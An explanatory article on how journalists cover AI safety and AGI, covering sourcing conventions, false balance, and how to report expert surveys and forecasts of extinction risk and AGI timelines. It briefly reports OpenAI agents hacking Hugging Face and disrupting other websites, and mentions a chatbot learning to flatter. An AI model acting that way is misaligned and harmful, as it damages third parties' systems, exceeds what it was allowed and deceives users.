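# How Journalists Cover AI Safety and AGI

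## The AI beat and the people it connects

Journalists who cover AI safety and artificial general intelligence report on what the most capable AI systems can do, what harm they might cause, and who decides how fast companies build them. The beat grew out of technology reporting, and political and business desks now cover it too. Its reporters connect the public with several groups that know a great deal about AI but rarely explain it to outsiders, including researchers at AI companies, officials who try to regulate those companies, and critics who trust neither. Few people will ever read a technical paper on the subject, so much of what the public knows about it comes from the news.

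### Terms of the subject

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do all or nearly all the intellectual work humans can do. Definitions differ, so a careful reporter says whose is being used. Shakeel Hashim, a journalist who writes the AI newsletter Transformer, gave Daniel Filan (2025) a broad definition in *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*, an episode of the research podcast AXRP. He described AGI as a system that can match people at everything, or nearly everything, they do. Taken literally, that includes physical work such as plumbing. A company that promises AGI by a certain year may mean something much narrower.

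Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything. Since September 2026 the US administration has also called all AI "superintelligence", so an official in Washington who says the word may mean an ordinary chatbot.

AI safety is research and policy aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. Part of it is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. If a company trains a chatbot to be helpful and it learns to flatter people instead, that is a small alignment failure. Existential risk, the most severe kind, is the risk of human extinction or of a comparable, irreversible loss. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models and are at the centre of debates about AI safety.

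Media researchers use two more terms, framing and agenda-setting. Framing means selecting and stressing some aspects of a subject so that readers see it in a certain way. Suppose a town builds a bicycle lane. One local paper writes about children cycling safely to school, the other about the forty parking spaces that shopkeepers lost, and both stories may be accurate. Agenda-setting is the influence of coverage on which subjects people think are important. If a paper puts burglaries on its front page every day for a month, its readers may well name crime as the town's biggest problem, even if there were more burglaries the year before.

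### Who covers advanced AI

Older coverage of AI was largely business coverage. Research on Canadian media, summarised by Nieman Lab, found that AI appeared more as a business story than a scientific one, with very few critical voices. Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* says coverage surged in 2023, when AI overtook other big technology stories such as cryptocurrency, but gives no figures. That year the *Financial Times* made Madhumita Murgia its first AI editor, according to Digiday. In December 2025 TIME put AI on its cover, naming "The Architects of AI" its Person of the Year. In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, and public attention to AI jumped again. Brett Neely, who edits AI coverage at the American public broadcaster NPR, said in *For reporters covering AI, keeping up with story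 is both tough and exciting* (Rose, 2026) that the resignation changed the pace of the work and the appetite for it, but not really the way NPR reports.

Technology desks covered AI first. In Filan's interview, Hashim said most AI reporting was in outlets such as The Verge, TechCrunch, Ars Technica and VentureBeat and in the technology sections of the big newspapers. Political and business reporters have since begun covering AI too. Neely thinks nobody can now separate the policy side of the beat from the business side, and the NPR team that handles it covers "power and influence". Talking Biz News, a site about business journalists, reported in 2026 that Bloomberg Government has a senior reporter for AI and government. *The Wall Street Journal* hired a reporter for cloud computing and AI infrastructure.

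The trade press has even narrower beats. The Information, a subscription outlet for people in the technology industry, moved Cory Weinberg, a senior reporter on stock-market listings, to cover only Anthropic, according to Talking Biz News. *The New York Times* hired Weinberg later in the year, according to Editor and Publisher's *The New York Times hires two new reporters on Tech team* (2026). A fair amount of expertise on this beat probably moves from specialist outlets to general newspapers in this way.

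Some of the best-known reporters have partly or entirely left institutions. Sharon Goldman quit *Fortune* to start Ground Level AI, a newsletter and podcast. Kevin Roose, formerly of *The New York Times*, and Casey Newton, founder of the newsletter Platformer, are taking their video show "Machine Gods" to NPR. Transformer's weekly digest gives most items a few words and a link, because Hashim thinks it is basically impossible for anyone to follow everything. Hashim says lots of AI researchers and journalists read it, as do quite a lot of policymakers.

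Other reporters cover how AI already affects people's lives, and their work often has nothing to do with AGI. Khari Johnson of the California news site CalMatters has covered AI since 2016, focusing on policing, schools and government. Johnson sat on a panel of reporters and researchers that the Knight Science Journalism Program at MIT convened in February 2026.

A job title with "AI" in it can mean reporting on AI or managing its use in the newsroom. Digiday's list of the first newsroom AI roles includes both Murgia, who covers AI, and Zach Seward, whose job at *The New York Times* was to oversee how the newsroom uses AI. A source who wants to reach "the AI editor" should check which job that person does.

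### How many there are, and what they have time for

*The Case for Journalism on AI*, a post from early 2025, reported that about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time and roughly 100 part-time, not counting those on fellowships from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that funds reporting on AI. A Tarbell staff member wrote the post, and the estimate came from Hashim, who also worked there. The post doesn't explain how the journalists were counted, and it was written to persuade people to enter the field, which a low number helps to do. Nobody seems to have published a newer worldwide figure.

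The 2025 figure is almost certainly too low by now. *Growing TIME's AI Coverage* (Jacobs and Altman, 2026), a memo that TIME's editors sent to staff in August 2026 and the magazine published, lists five AI and technology writers in London, Washington and, from January, San Francisco. They work under a senior editor, and another colleague contributes from Asia. TIME also plans to publish the newsletter five days a week. Five writers is roughly a quarter of the number of full-time reporters Hashim counted worldwide, though the comparison is loose because not all five will write only about AI.

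AI is one of the few subjects on which newsrooms are adding people while journalism as a whole shrinks. *The Washington Post* laid off a third of its staff on a single day in February 2026, closing its sports section and several foreign bureaus (Bauder, 2026), but still hired a new graduate that year to cover technology and AI. Everything-PR (2026), a public relations site drawing on a tracker from the trade paper *Press Gazette*, reports 3,434 confirmed job cuts across US and UK journalism in 2025 and more than 2,300 in the first half of 2026. AI reporters still depend on copy editors, lawyers, and statehouse colleagues who know how bills move through the legislature, and newsrooms are cutting those jobs.

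Money also affects what gets written. Outlets that depend on clicks have little reason to fund weeks of reporting, according to the Tarbell post. Subscriptions can fund reporting instead. The newsletter Understanding AI told readers in *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom* that their payments now cover the salary of Kai Williams, a reporter whom Tarbell previously supported. According to TheWrap's *The Information Promotes Nick Wingfield to Co-Executive Editor*, The Information is looking to add reporters. Its readers mostly have a professional reason to pay, though, so its model may not work for a general audience.

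AI companies largely set the timing of coverage. When one announces a model, everyone writes about it the same day. Marisa Porto, who teaches local journalism at the University of North Carolina, told Straight Arrow that journalists tend not to report afterwards whether the product worked, whether anyone adopted it, and what it cost them. Those answers take months, and by then there is another model to cover. Felix Simon, a researcher at Oxford, has noticed reporters accepting developers' claims without serious scrutiny while paying too little attention to what the technology is already doing. Charlie Warzel of *The Atlantic* says coverage is alike partly because journalists see a subject all over their own social media feeds and conclude that the whole world is talking about it.

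Neely gave Rose an unusually frank example of the consequences. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. It later emerged that the agents had also disrupted, or tried to disrupt, other websites. The information came out in pieces and was hard to understand, and NPR did not grasp at first how serious it was. Neely says it took a few days to respond properly. NPR is a large organisation with a team on the subject, and a regional paper with one technology reporter would presumably have needed longer or only run a wire story.

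Companies also need reporters less than they used to. The Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026) reports that politicians and business figures are concluding they can bypass the news media and give interviews to friendlier hosts. Reporters on the AI beat therefore have less access to chief executives and are more tempted to be grateful when they get it.

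### The terms on which people talk

Government officials and employees of AI companies often speak to reporters only under certain conditions, and the terms for those conditions don't have fully settled meanings. The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, sorts them into four, which AP (2024) defines in almost the same words as AP did in 2009. On the record, the reporter can use everything and name the speaker. On background, the reporter can publish the information under conditions negotiated with the speaker, usually that the speaker is identified by position instead of name. On deep background, the reporter can use the information but cannot attribute it to anyone. Off the record, the reporter cannot publish the information.

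Journalists use "off the record" in more than one sense. AP lets its staff take what they heard off the record to other sources and try to get it on the record there, and The Verge's *Ethics Statement* has the same exception. Tom Jones, writing for the journalism institute Poynter in 2021, described a stricter custom under which the reporter does not repeat the information to anyone. A researcher who means the strict version is safer saying so, since the reporter may be following the other one.

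Both sides have to agree to any of these terms before the source talks. Jones describes a *Washington Post* columnist who emailed a Politico newsletter with "OFF THE RECORD" in the subject line. The newsletter's writer hadn't agreed to this and published the email. Jones thought this was technically correct, but noted that many found it a crummy thing to do to a colleague. Jones adds that reporters sometimes honour a request that came too late because they will need the source again.

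Technology outlets have grown stricter with company spokespeople. The Verge changed its policy in 2021, when its editor, Nilay Patel, complained that communications staff at big technology companies used background briefings to escape accountability. Spokespeople now speak to The Verge on the record by default. If it does agree to background, it will write "company spokesperson" and never "a source familiar", a phrase that makes an official line look like a leak. The Markup, an investigative outlet, does not take statements from spokespeople on background or off the record. These protections make more sense for junior researchers with something to lose, and the stricter policies are not aimed at them.

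Under an embargo, a company gives a reporter early access to a product or paper, and the reporter agrees to publish nothing before a set time. The Verge accepts embargoes so that its reviewers can try a product before release. Reporters get a few days to read and test, but every outlet then publishes at once, on the company's schedule, which is probably one more reason release-day stories look alike.

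Many meetings between researchers, officials and reporters run under the Chatham House Rule, named after the London institute. Under the Rule, participants may use what they hear but may reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation" of the speaker or of anyone else present. It is stricter than background in one respect, because a reporter on background could agree with a source on "an Anthropic researcher", while the Rule forbids naming the employer. It is less strict than off the record, because reporters may use what was said. Chatham House itself goes off the record when it judges the Rule too weak.

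### Four groups and the gaps between them

Much of the friction on this beat comes from ordinary differences in working habits.

| | Knows best | Talks mostly to | Works in | Fears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company and technical researchers | How models behave in tests, including unpublished results | One another, at workshops and online | Days to months | A headline that makes a hedged finding certain |
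| Policy staff | What a bill says and who will fight it | Legislators, lawyers, lobbyists | Months to years | A loophole, or a rule that technology outruns |
| Critics of the industry | Failures and harms of AI already in use | Affected people, academics, campaigners | Days for a post, years for a study | Doing a company's marketing for it |
| The press | How to set one account against another | All of these, and spokespeople | Hours to weeks | Printing an error, or missing the story |

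Some of these people have more than one role. Nataliya Kos'myna, another member of the MIT panel, is a research scientist at the MIT Media Lab and holds a visiting position at Google. She also helped UNESCO draft its recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. Hashim is a journalist who also gives grants to journalists.

A good deal of what researchers and policy people know has never reached paper. Hashim's example for Filan was the compute threshold, a rule that applies to an AI model only if its training used more than a set amount of computing power. Lots of people in AI policy had good reasons for favouring such thresholds, Hashim said, and hardly anyone had written the reasons down briefly and plainly. A reporter who phones around will hear that thresholds are obviously sensible, and may take this for groupthink when it's really an argument that nobody has bothered to spell out.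 (It can also be groupthink. From outside the two look much the same.)

The fast pace also causes problems. After the Coxon resignation, Anthropic and OpenAI both promoted third-party evaluators, outside groups that test models before release. When NPR's Huo Jingnan asked about them, the evaluators complained of too little time, and all the researchers Huo talked to said that test results do not predict a model's behavior very well. Officials who want to base a licensing rule on those tests need to hear this, as do editors who want to know by deadline whether a new model is safe.

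Journalists also tend to rely on a narrow range of sources. A 2018 study found that academics made up around 17% of the sources in news articles on AI. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* later tracked news mentions of the 150 most cited academic AI experts in the UK and the US. In both countries, the ten most mentioned experts received more than 70% of the mentions. Those figures predate the AI boom and the names have surely changed, but reporters on deadline still call sources who have answered before.

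The widest gap Hashim described to Filan between journalists and alignment researchers was over AGI itself. The two spoke at a workshop for alignment researchers shortly before the US election of November 2024, and Filan released the interview in January 2025. Hashim said that people at the workshop saw a small but real chance of AGI by the end of 2025, while most journalists did not believe it was possible at all, let alone close. Hashim called the journalists' scepticism justified, since technologists have promised to change the world many times and were often talking rubbish, but thought many reporters were wrong to conclude that talk of AGI was marketing. Hashim took the belief in AGI to be sincere and wanted journalists to treat it as a hypothetical, working through what would happen to the economy or politics if AGI did arrive in two years.

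Filan said that magazines ran sympathetic profiles of people who expected AGI soon but ignored them in the rest of their coverage. Hashim attributed this to journalists treating the idea as an interesting, eccentric belief. Filan compared it to the way a newspaper might profile Christians who expect the end times without running a column on which candidate would hasten the second coming. Filan also bet that *The New York Times* had not recently run a piece on whether Harris or Trump would be better on AGI catastrophes. An opinion column on that question appeared a few days after the recording.

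AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, which supports the sceptics, but newsrooms have still moved a long way towards what Hashim asked for. *The Wall Street Journal* advertised for an editor to lead coverage of, among other things, "the high-stakes race for superintelligence". In the week after the Coxon story, NPR ran a basic explanatory conversation about why some people fear for humanity, and tried to separate the hyperbole from what deserves concern. This shows that editors now think the subject matters, though plenty of them may not expect AGI soon.

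Journalists still disagree about how much to cover what AI might do in the future. Warzel told Straight Arrow that a healthy press should concentrate on what is possible now and leave hypotheticals to the industry, which is almost the reverse of Hashim's advice. Neely wants NPR to talk about specific harms happening today, and not only about whether somebody is building Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. But what counts as hypothetical keeps changing. When Filan and Hashim spoke in 2024, AI agents breaking into another company's systems would have counted as a hypothetical. Two years later, Neely named such a break-in when Rose asked what NPR should have covered more.

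## Weighing claims about AGI and human extinction

Much of AI reporting involves predictions that nobody can check by deadline. When a chief executive promises AGI within two years, or a researcher puts the chance of human extinction at 10%, the reporter has to decide how much weight to give the claim. Repeating the prediction and naming its source is accurate, but it gives readers almost no help in deciding whether to believe it.

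### Whether AGI deserves serious coverage

Hashim's *The media reckons with AGI*, a Nieman Lab essay from the end of 2024, started from what people at AI companies believe. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had told the US Senate that AGI was "an entirely serious goal". Many insiders expected to reach it within two years, and even Yann LeCun, then at Meta and long a sceptic, expected it within a decade or two. Hashim acknowledged that they could all be wrong. The argument holds if they have a reasonable chance of being right, because AGI's effects on work, war and politics would be enormous and almost everyone thinking hard about those effects worked for the companies.

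Several well-known columnists came to a similar view around the same time, on different evidence. *Q&A* (2025), a *Columbia Journalism Review* interview with the technology critic Max Read, quotes Ezra Klein of *The New York Times* as saying that person after person from AI labs and government had told him AGI was about to arrive. Casey Newton preferred evidence that readers could look up. In Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, he cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the quarter-trillion dollars that technology companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2025, and a file of real uses, such as catching scams and restoring a patient's lost voice. Roose (2025), in *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready*, predicted that one or more companies would probably claim to have built AGI in 2026 or 2027. A prediction that companies will claim to have AGI is much easier to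 get right than a prediction that they will build it, and a careless summary would confuse the two.

None of this helps much in predicting when AGI will arrive. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and probably the best-known sceptic, told Newton by email that "babies double in size every month or two until they don't". When Newton pointed out that GPT-4 correctly answered the questions Marcus had used to show earlier models' failures, Marcus replied that companies train new models on the published examples. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, Marcus agreed that AGI will matter a great deal when it comes, but disputed that it was imminent.

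Read objects to the term "AGI" itself. He told CJR that it has no accepted definition with a measurable component, and that people picture Dr Frankenstein throwing a switch when the real process is gradual and already under way. In *The AI backlash backlash*, he listed some of the things a person might mean by "AGI is coming soon": a superintelligence is about to wake up, computers will do email jobs, or AI companies will stop losing money. The last has some basis, since The Information had reported that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits for early investors. Read thinks journalists who announce that AGI is coming help the companies raise money, and that journalists can drop the term and still write that AI is powerful.

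The best reply to Read is that reporters can define a vague word by asking the source which tasks the system would do, how well and at what cost, and printing the answer. Dropping the word would make it hard to report what the companies say they are building, and Read concedes that people in the industry use it.

Marcus also criticizes journalists for not checking past predictions. In August 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that something like human-level AI could be two or three years away. By early 2025 Amodei was talking mostly about 2026 or 2027. In *Hype, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the podcasters who love him*, Marcus complained that Roose and Newton had interviewed Amodei without asking about the earlier date. They should have asked, but the passage Marcus quotes is a hedged remark about a model that would seem like "a generally well-educated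 human" even after an hour's conversation. Marcus interprets this as a forecast of AGI, a term not used in the passage, and on that basis it was wrong, but it was roughly right as Amodei worded it.

In the same essay, Marcus mocked the idea that AI would soon write nearly all code, noting that Anthropic was advertising many engineering jobs. Eighteen months later, the journalist Jesse Singal wrote that a large and growing share of programmers were supervising AI agents instead of programming. Job listings were sensible to check, but they turned out to be a poor guide.

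In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies media coverage of technology, traces much of the talk of extinction to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, and the overlapping rationalist community, which grew up around online forums about clear thinking. Weiss-Blatt wants every story that raises fears of out-of-control AI to say who is warning, which ideas shaped the warning and who pays for the work. Readership gives newsrooms a reason to like such stories. A *Guardian* writer reported that a piece on worst-case AI scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as its best-case companion.

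Singal, who discloses that he donates to effective altruist causes, argues in *Will AI Kill You?* that odd people with an odd philosophy can still be right. He adds that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whom critics of the doomers like to cite as a calmer voice, has more reason than anyone to oppose a panic. Weiss-Blatt says that any sweeping prediction deserves a question about motive, so the two disagree less than they seem to. Motive is worth a sentence in the story, but a reporter can't judge from it whether the warning is correct.

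A single story could also do what both Hashim and Read ask for. Hashim wants more reporting on what would follow if the companies succeed, and Read wants journalists to stop borrowing the companies' vocabulary. Events since 2024 have supported Newton over Marcus on whether the models would keep improving, but they don't settle how soon AI will do everything people can do, or whether it will then be dangerous.

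### False balance and the climate comparison

Hashim's essay opens with climate change. In 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that man-made warming was real and potentially catastrophic. Hashim says journalists then spent decades presenting both sides, which led the public and policymakers to take the problem too lightly.

False balance means giving two sides equal weight when the evidence or expert opinion is not evenly split. The classic evidence for it comes from *Balance as Bias* (2004), by Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff. They took a random sample of 636 articles on global warming that four leading US newspapers published between 1988 and 2002, and coded how each one treated the human role. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural variation explained the warming. About 35% gave both views but stressed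 the human contribution. Scientists had by then largely agreed that humans were contributing, so reporters who followed the respected practice of giving both sides equal attention gave readers a wrong idea of where the science stood.

To apply the lesson to AI, a reporter would need to know how far experts agree, and they disagree widely. For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and specialists, chosen because they disagreed about the danger. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Experts outside the study are divided too. In CJR's *Q&A* (2023), John Mecklin, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described significant differences among scientists and policy experts over whether AGI will happen at all.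 A newspaper that treated people who doubt that AI will cause extinction the way it now treats climate deniers would imply a consensus that doesn't exist.

Climate scientists can check their models against measured temperatures, but the case for human extinction by AI rests on arguments and on far smaller incidents. The commercial interests are also harder to interpret. Oil companies gained from doubt about warming, whereas the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The linguist Emily Bender called such warnings a distraction from harms the companies were already causing.

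It isn't clear who counts as an expert. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many machine learning specialists have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. ("P(doom)" is industry slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster.) One could discount their doubts for that reason, or equally worry that most people who study a danger for a living chose the job because they already believed in it.

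Hashim's comparison works better with 1988 than with 2004. When Hansen testified in 1988, his colleagues were still arguing about how confident anyone could be. A fair story would have said that a serious scientist was giving a serious warning and that others weren't yet convinced, which is also a reasonable description of AI now.

Part of the Boykoffs' lesson does carry over, which is that the mix of voices should resemble the spread of opinion. A story that quotes only a researcher certain of doom and one who calls the idea nonsense leaves out the large group in between. False balance is a real risk on some narrower questions, where opinion is lopsided. Marcus cites a survey by AAAI, a leading AI society, in which more than 84% of respondents said that neural networks alone would not be enough to reach AGI. A story in the spring of 2025 that quoted only people who expected the existing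 approach to produce AGI soon left out most of the field.

### What the largest survey asked

The figures that reporters quote most often come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In the fall of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues. They published the results in January 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Each respondent saw one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

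| Cause and period in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are, so a minority of very high answers pulls it up. People call both the "average", but in the first and third rows the mean is about three times the median. A reporter should therefore say "median" or "half gave 5% or less".

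Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could end in disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined, yet its median in the second row is twice as high. Nobody contradicted themselves, because different people answered each version, but the result shows how much the wording alone can change the answer. Journalists who emphasize the difference between 5% and 10% are reading too much into it.

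The estimated dates varied even more with the question. One group estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. Another group answered a similar-sounding question, when all occupations would become fully automatable, and the corresponding year was 2116. The form of the question also mattered. On the first question, the midpoint was 17 years away for people who named the year by which they would give a 50% chance, and 34 years away for people who gave their chances for fixed years.

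"Experts predict human-level AI in 2047" presents a calculated date as a shared opinion, though no survey respondent may have given that year. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points, averaged all the curves, and found the year in which the average crossed 50%.

Only 15% of the people invited took part, which matters if they think differently from those who didn't. Of those who answered a question about AI's long-run effects, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If none of the people who didn't take part agreed with them, the share among everyone invited would be about 6%. If all of them agreed, it would be about 91%. The numbers alone can't narrow that range, so the reporter has to ask who was likely not to take part.

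In *FAQ*, a defence of the method from October 2025, Grace argues that worried people did not inflate the result. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the question about extinction. The best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, and they are unlikely to have joined to sound an alarm. This seems to answer the charge that activists produced the figure, though people can decline to take part for other reasons. Women, for example, took part at about two-thirds of the usual rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad.

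Grace more openly admits another weakness, that "disempowerment" could cover a world in which everyone survives but has no say. Some evidence suggests that few respondents had literal extinction in mind. People who write 5% also may not mean it. In a related study, college graduates gave estimates almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning. Grace replies that someone who means one in a million would round to 0% or 1%, and that nobody seems to have repeated the finding.

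### Three headlines from the same answers

The first of these headlines is accurate:

- "Typical AI researcher in 2023 survey put risk of extinction or similar disaster at 5%"

So is the second, which sounds a good deal more alarming:

- "Over a third of AI researchers in 2023 survey saw at least a 10% chance of outcome as bad as extinction"

The third is misleading:

- "Half of AI experts say there's a 10% chance AI will wipe out humanity"

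Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, depending on the question. The third headline uses only the highest figure, which came from the question about losing control. It leaves out "at least" and the possibility of disempowerment, describes the respondents as "AI experts" in general, and uses the present tense for answers given in 2023. The wording "say there's" also makes a guess sound like a measurement.

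Both headlines are accurate but will leave readers with different impressions, so an article under either one should include both figures. It should also mention that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance of something as bad as extinction, so "optimist" and "doomer" are poor labels for the people in this survey.

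Journalists can report extinction estimates accurately in little space. Wallace-Wells (2025), in the *New York Times* newsletter *We're already living in the post-A.I. future*, wrote in one sentence that between a third and a half of top researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction "or some equally bad outcome". PYMNTS got most of the numbers right in its trade-press story *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, but reported that researchers had released the survey "this month". A journal had just published it, but the answers were about two years old, which is a long time on this subject.

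### Newer surveys

Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 still described the results as coming soon. The Forecasting Research Institute has more recent figures from a panel it questions regularly, made up of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have proven records of accurate prediction. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's May and June 2026 estimates of the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive died within five years.

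The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. The headline "Experts see 10% chance of AI catastrophe" would leave out the condition that progress is rapid. A reader who thinks slow and rapid progress equally likely, and ignores everything in between, would get 6%. The institute summarised the difference between the two scenarios as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030, the estimates were 0.08% and 1%, about a twelvefold difference.

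These figures can't show whether experts have become more or less worried since 2023, because the question changed. The death of a tenth of humanity would be the worst disaster in recorded history, but it would not be extinction. The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the public's median was 35%.

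Some other figures look like expert survey results but aren't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked attendees at a Harvard event on the subject nearly the same question that AI Impacts asked researchers. The attendees' median answer before the event was around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure, most likely because such events attract worried people. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models. That result could attract headlines, but models learn from what people have written, so their answers are hardly independent evidence about the risk.

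Survey organisers can also misreport their own results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* initially reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader objected that this didn't match the question the panel had answered, and the institute corrected its wording. Reporters working from a press release should compare its claims with the survey questions, which takes a few minutes.

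### Who made the forecast, and how the last one turned out

Journalists need to know how a forecast defines AGI before they can report it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it unusually precisely, as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition excludes physical work such as plumbing, so AGI in this sense could arrive long before the broader version that Hashim described to Filan.

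The panel's answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, though the institute's summary gives 2050 as the median forecast. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they did, the median expert gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. Half of 80% is 40%, and the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the later 2050s. These figures are approximate, since multiplying two medians isn't strictly correct. A careful sentence would read: "In spring 2026 the typical expert on the panel saw about a 40% chance of AI that outperforms top professionals at desk work by 2050."

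A forecaster's track record also matters, but nobody has one for AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that even experts, who know the systems, have never been able to check an AGI forecast against the outcome. Reporters can look instead at how the same people did on shorter-term questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the answers 169 people gave in 2022 to 38 questions on subjects including AI, climate and nuclear war. Superforecasters and subject specialists did about equally well, so belonging to either group is not enough reason to trust a forecast.

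Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In spring 2026 the institute's panel estimated the length of the software tasks, measured by how long they would take a human expert, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours. A preview of an Anthropic model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies passed that before August. Todd, who is more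 bullish on AI than most, had himself greatly underestimated how well it would do on a hard mathematics test.

This counts against Read's 2025 argument that even the smartest insiders had little credibility on timelines. Over the period Todd scored, a reporter who ignored company leaders would have been further from the truth than one who discounted their claims slightly. But Todd scored claims about things like revenue and test results, which can be checked at the end of the year. A good record on those is some reason to listen to a person about AGI, but a much weaker reason to trust their estimate of the probability of extinction, which depends on how AI systems would behave and how governments would respond.

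The AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, updated its forecasts in November 2026. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, every author thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. It would be wrong to report that "AI 2027 authors say superintelligence is coming next year," because replacing AI researchers is a narrower achievement and the forecast assumes no such slowdown. The group gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company, which reporters can check with someone who doubts it.

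The story should also give the range of a forecast, because a headline with a single year can hide nearly all of the uncertainty. A comment under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how uncertain two of the project's forecasters were in January 2026 about when superintelligence would arrive. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2195.

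## Finding sources and getting them to talk

A few companies hold much of the evidence about advanced AI. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 depended on an estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at one of these companies, which outsiders can't properly check. Reporters need sources who have seen what the public hasn't, but most of these people have some reason to describe it selectively or keep quiet.

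### Executives and press offices

Executives know what a company plans, what it earns and what it has decided not to release. They also own shares, and Anthropic's executives were preparing a stock market listing in late 2026. Reporters often wonder whether executives' warnings about AI are sincere. Semafor's technology editor, Albergotti (2025), addressed this in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, after the White House AI czar, David Sacks, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of fear-mongering to win favourable regulation. Albergotti judged from long experience of corporate talk that Clark and Dario Amodei were sincere. That is probably right, but a sincere executive can be mistaken about the technology or leave out facts that embarrass the company.

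Journalists can check promises more easily than sincerity. At a conference summarised in the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026), Joanna Kao of the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism, described going back to old announcements to see whether what people said would happen did.

*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, from the newsletter Obsolete, shows how this works. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures, ASL-4, by the time one of its models reached the third. When the company released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in 2025, Obsolete compared the current policy with the old one and reported that the current one did not publicly define ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated, and Anthropic had already discussed the change in a marked-up PDF on its website. After publication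 the company wrote again to say that the current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. The story became less dramatic but more accurate when Obsolete added this, along with a note that the original promise had been more specific.

Press officers know the company's agreed line and may know little else, so they are most useful for confirming or correcting something a reporter has already found. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* began with a LinkedIn post in which the head of OpenAI's Preparedness team announced that he had become an intern on a healthcare team. A spokesperson explained how the company had reorganised its safety work only after Obsolete asked.

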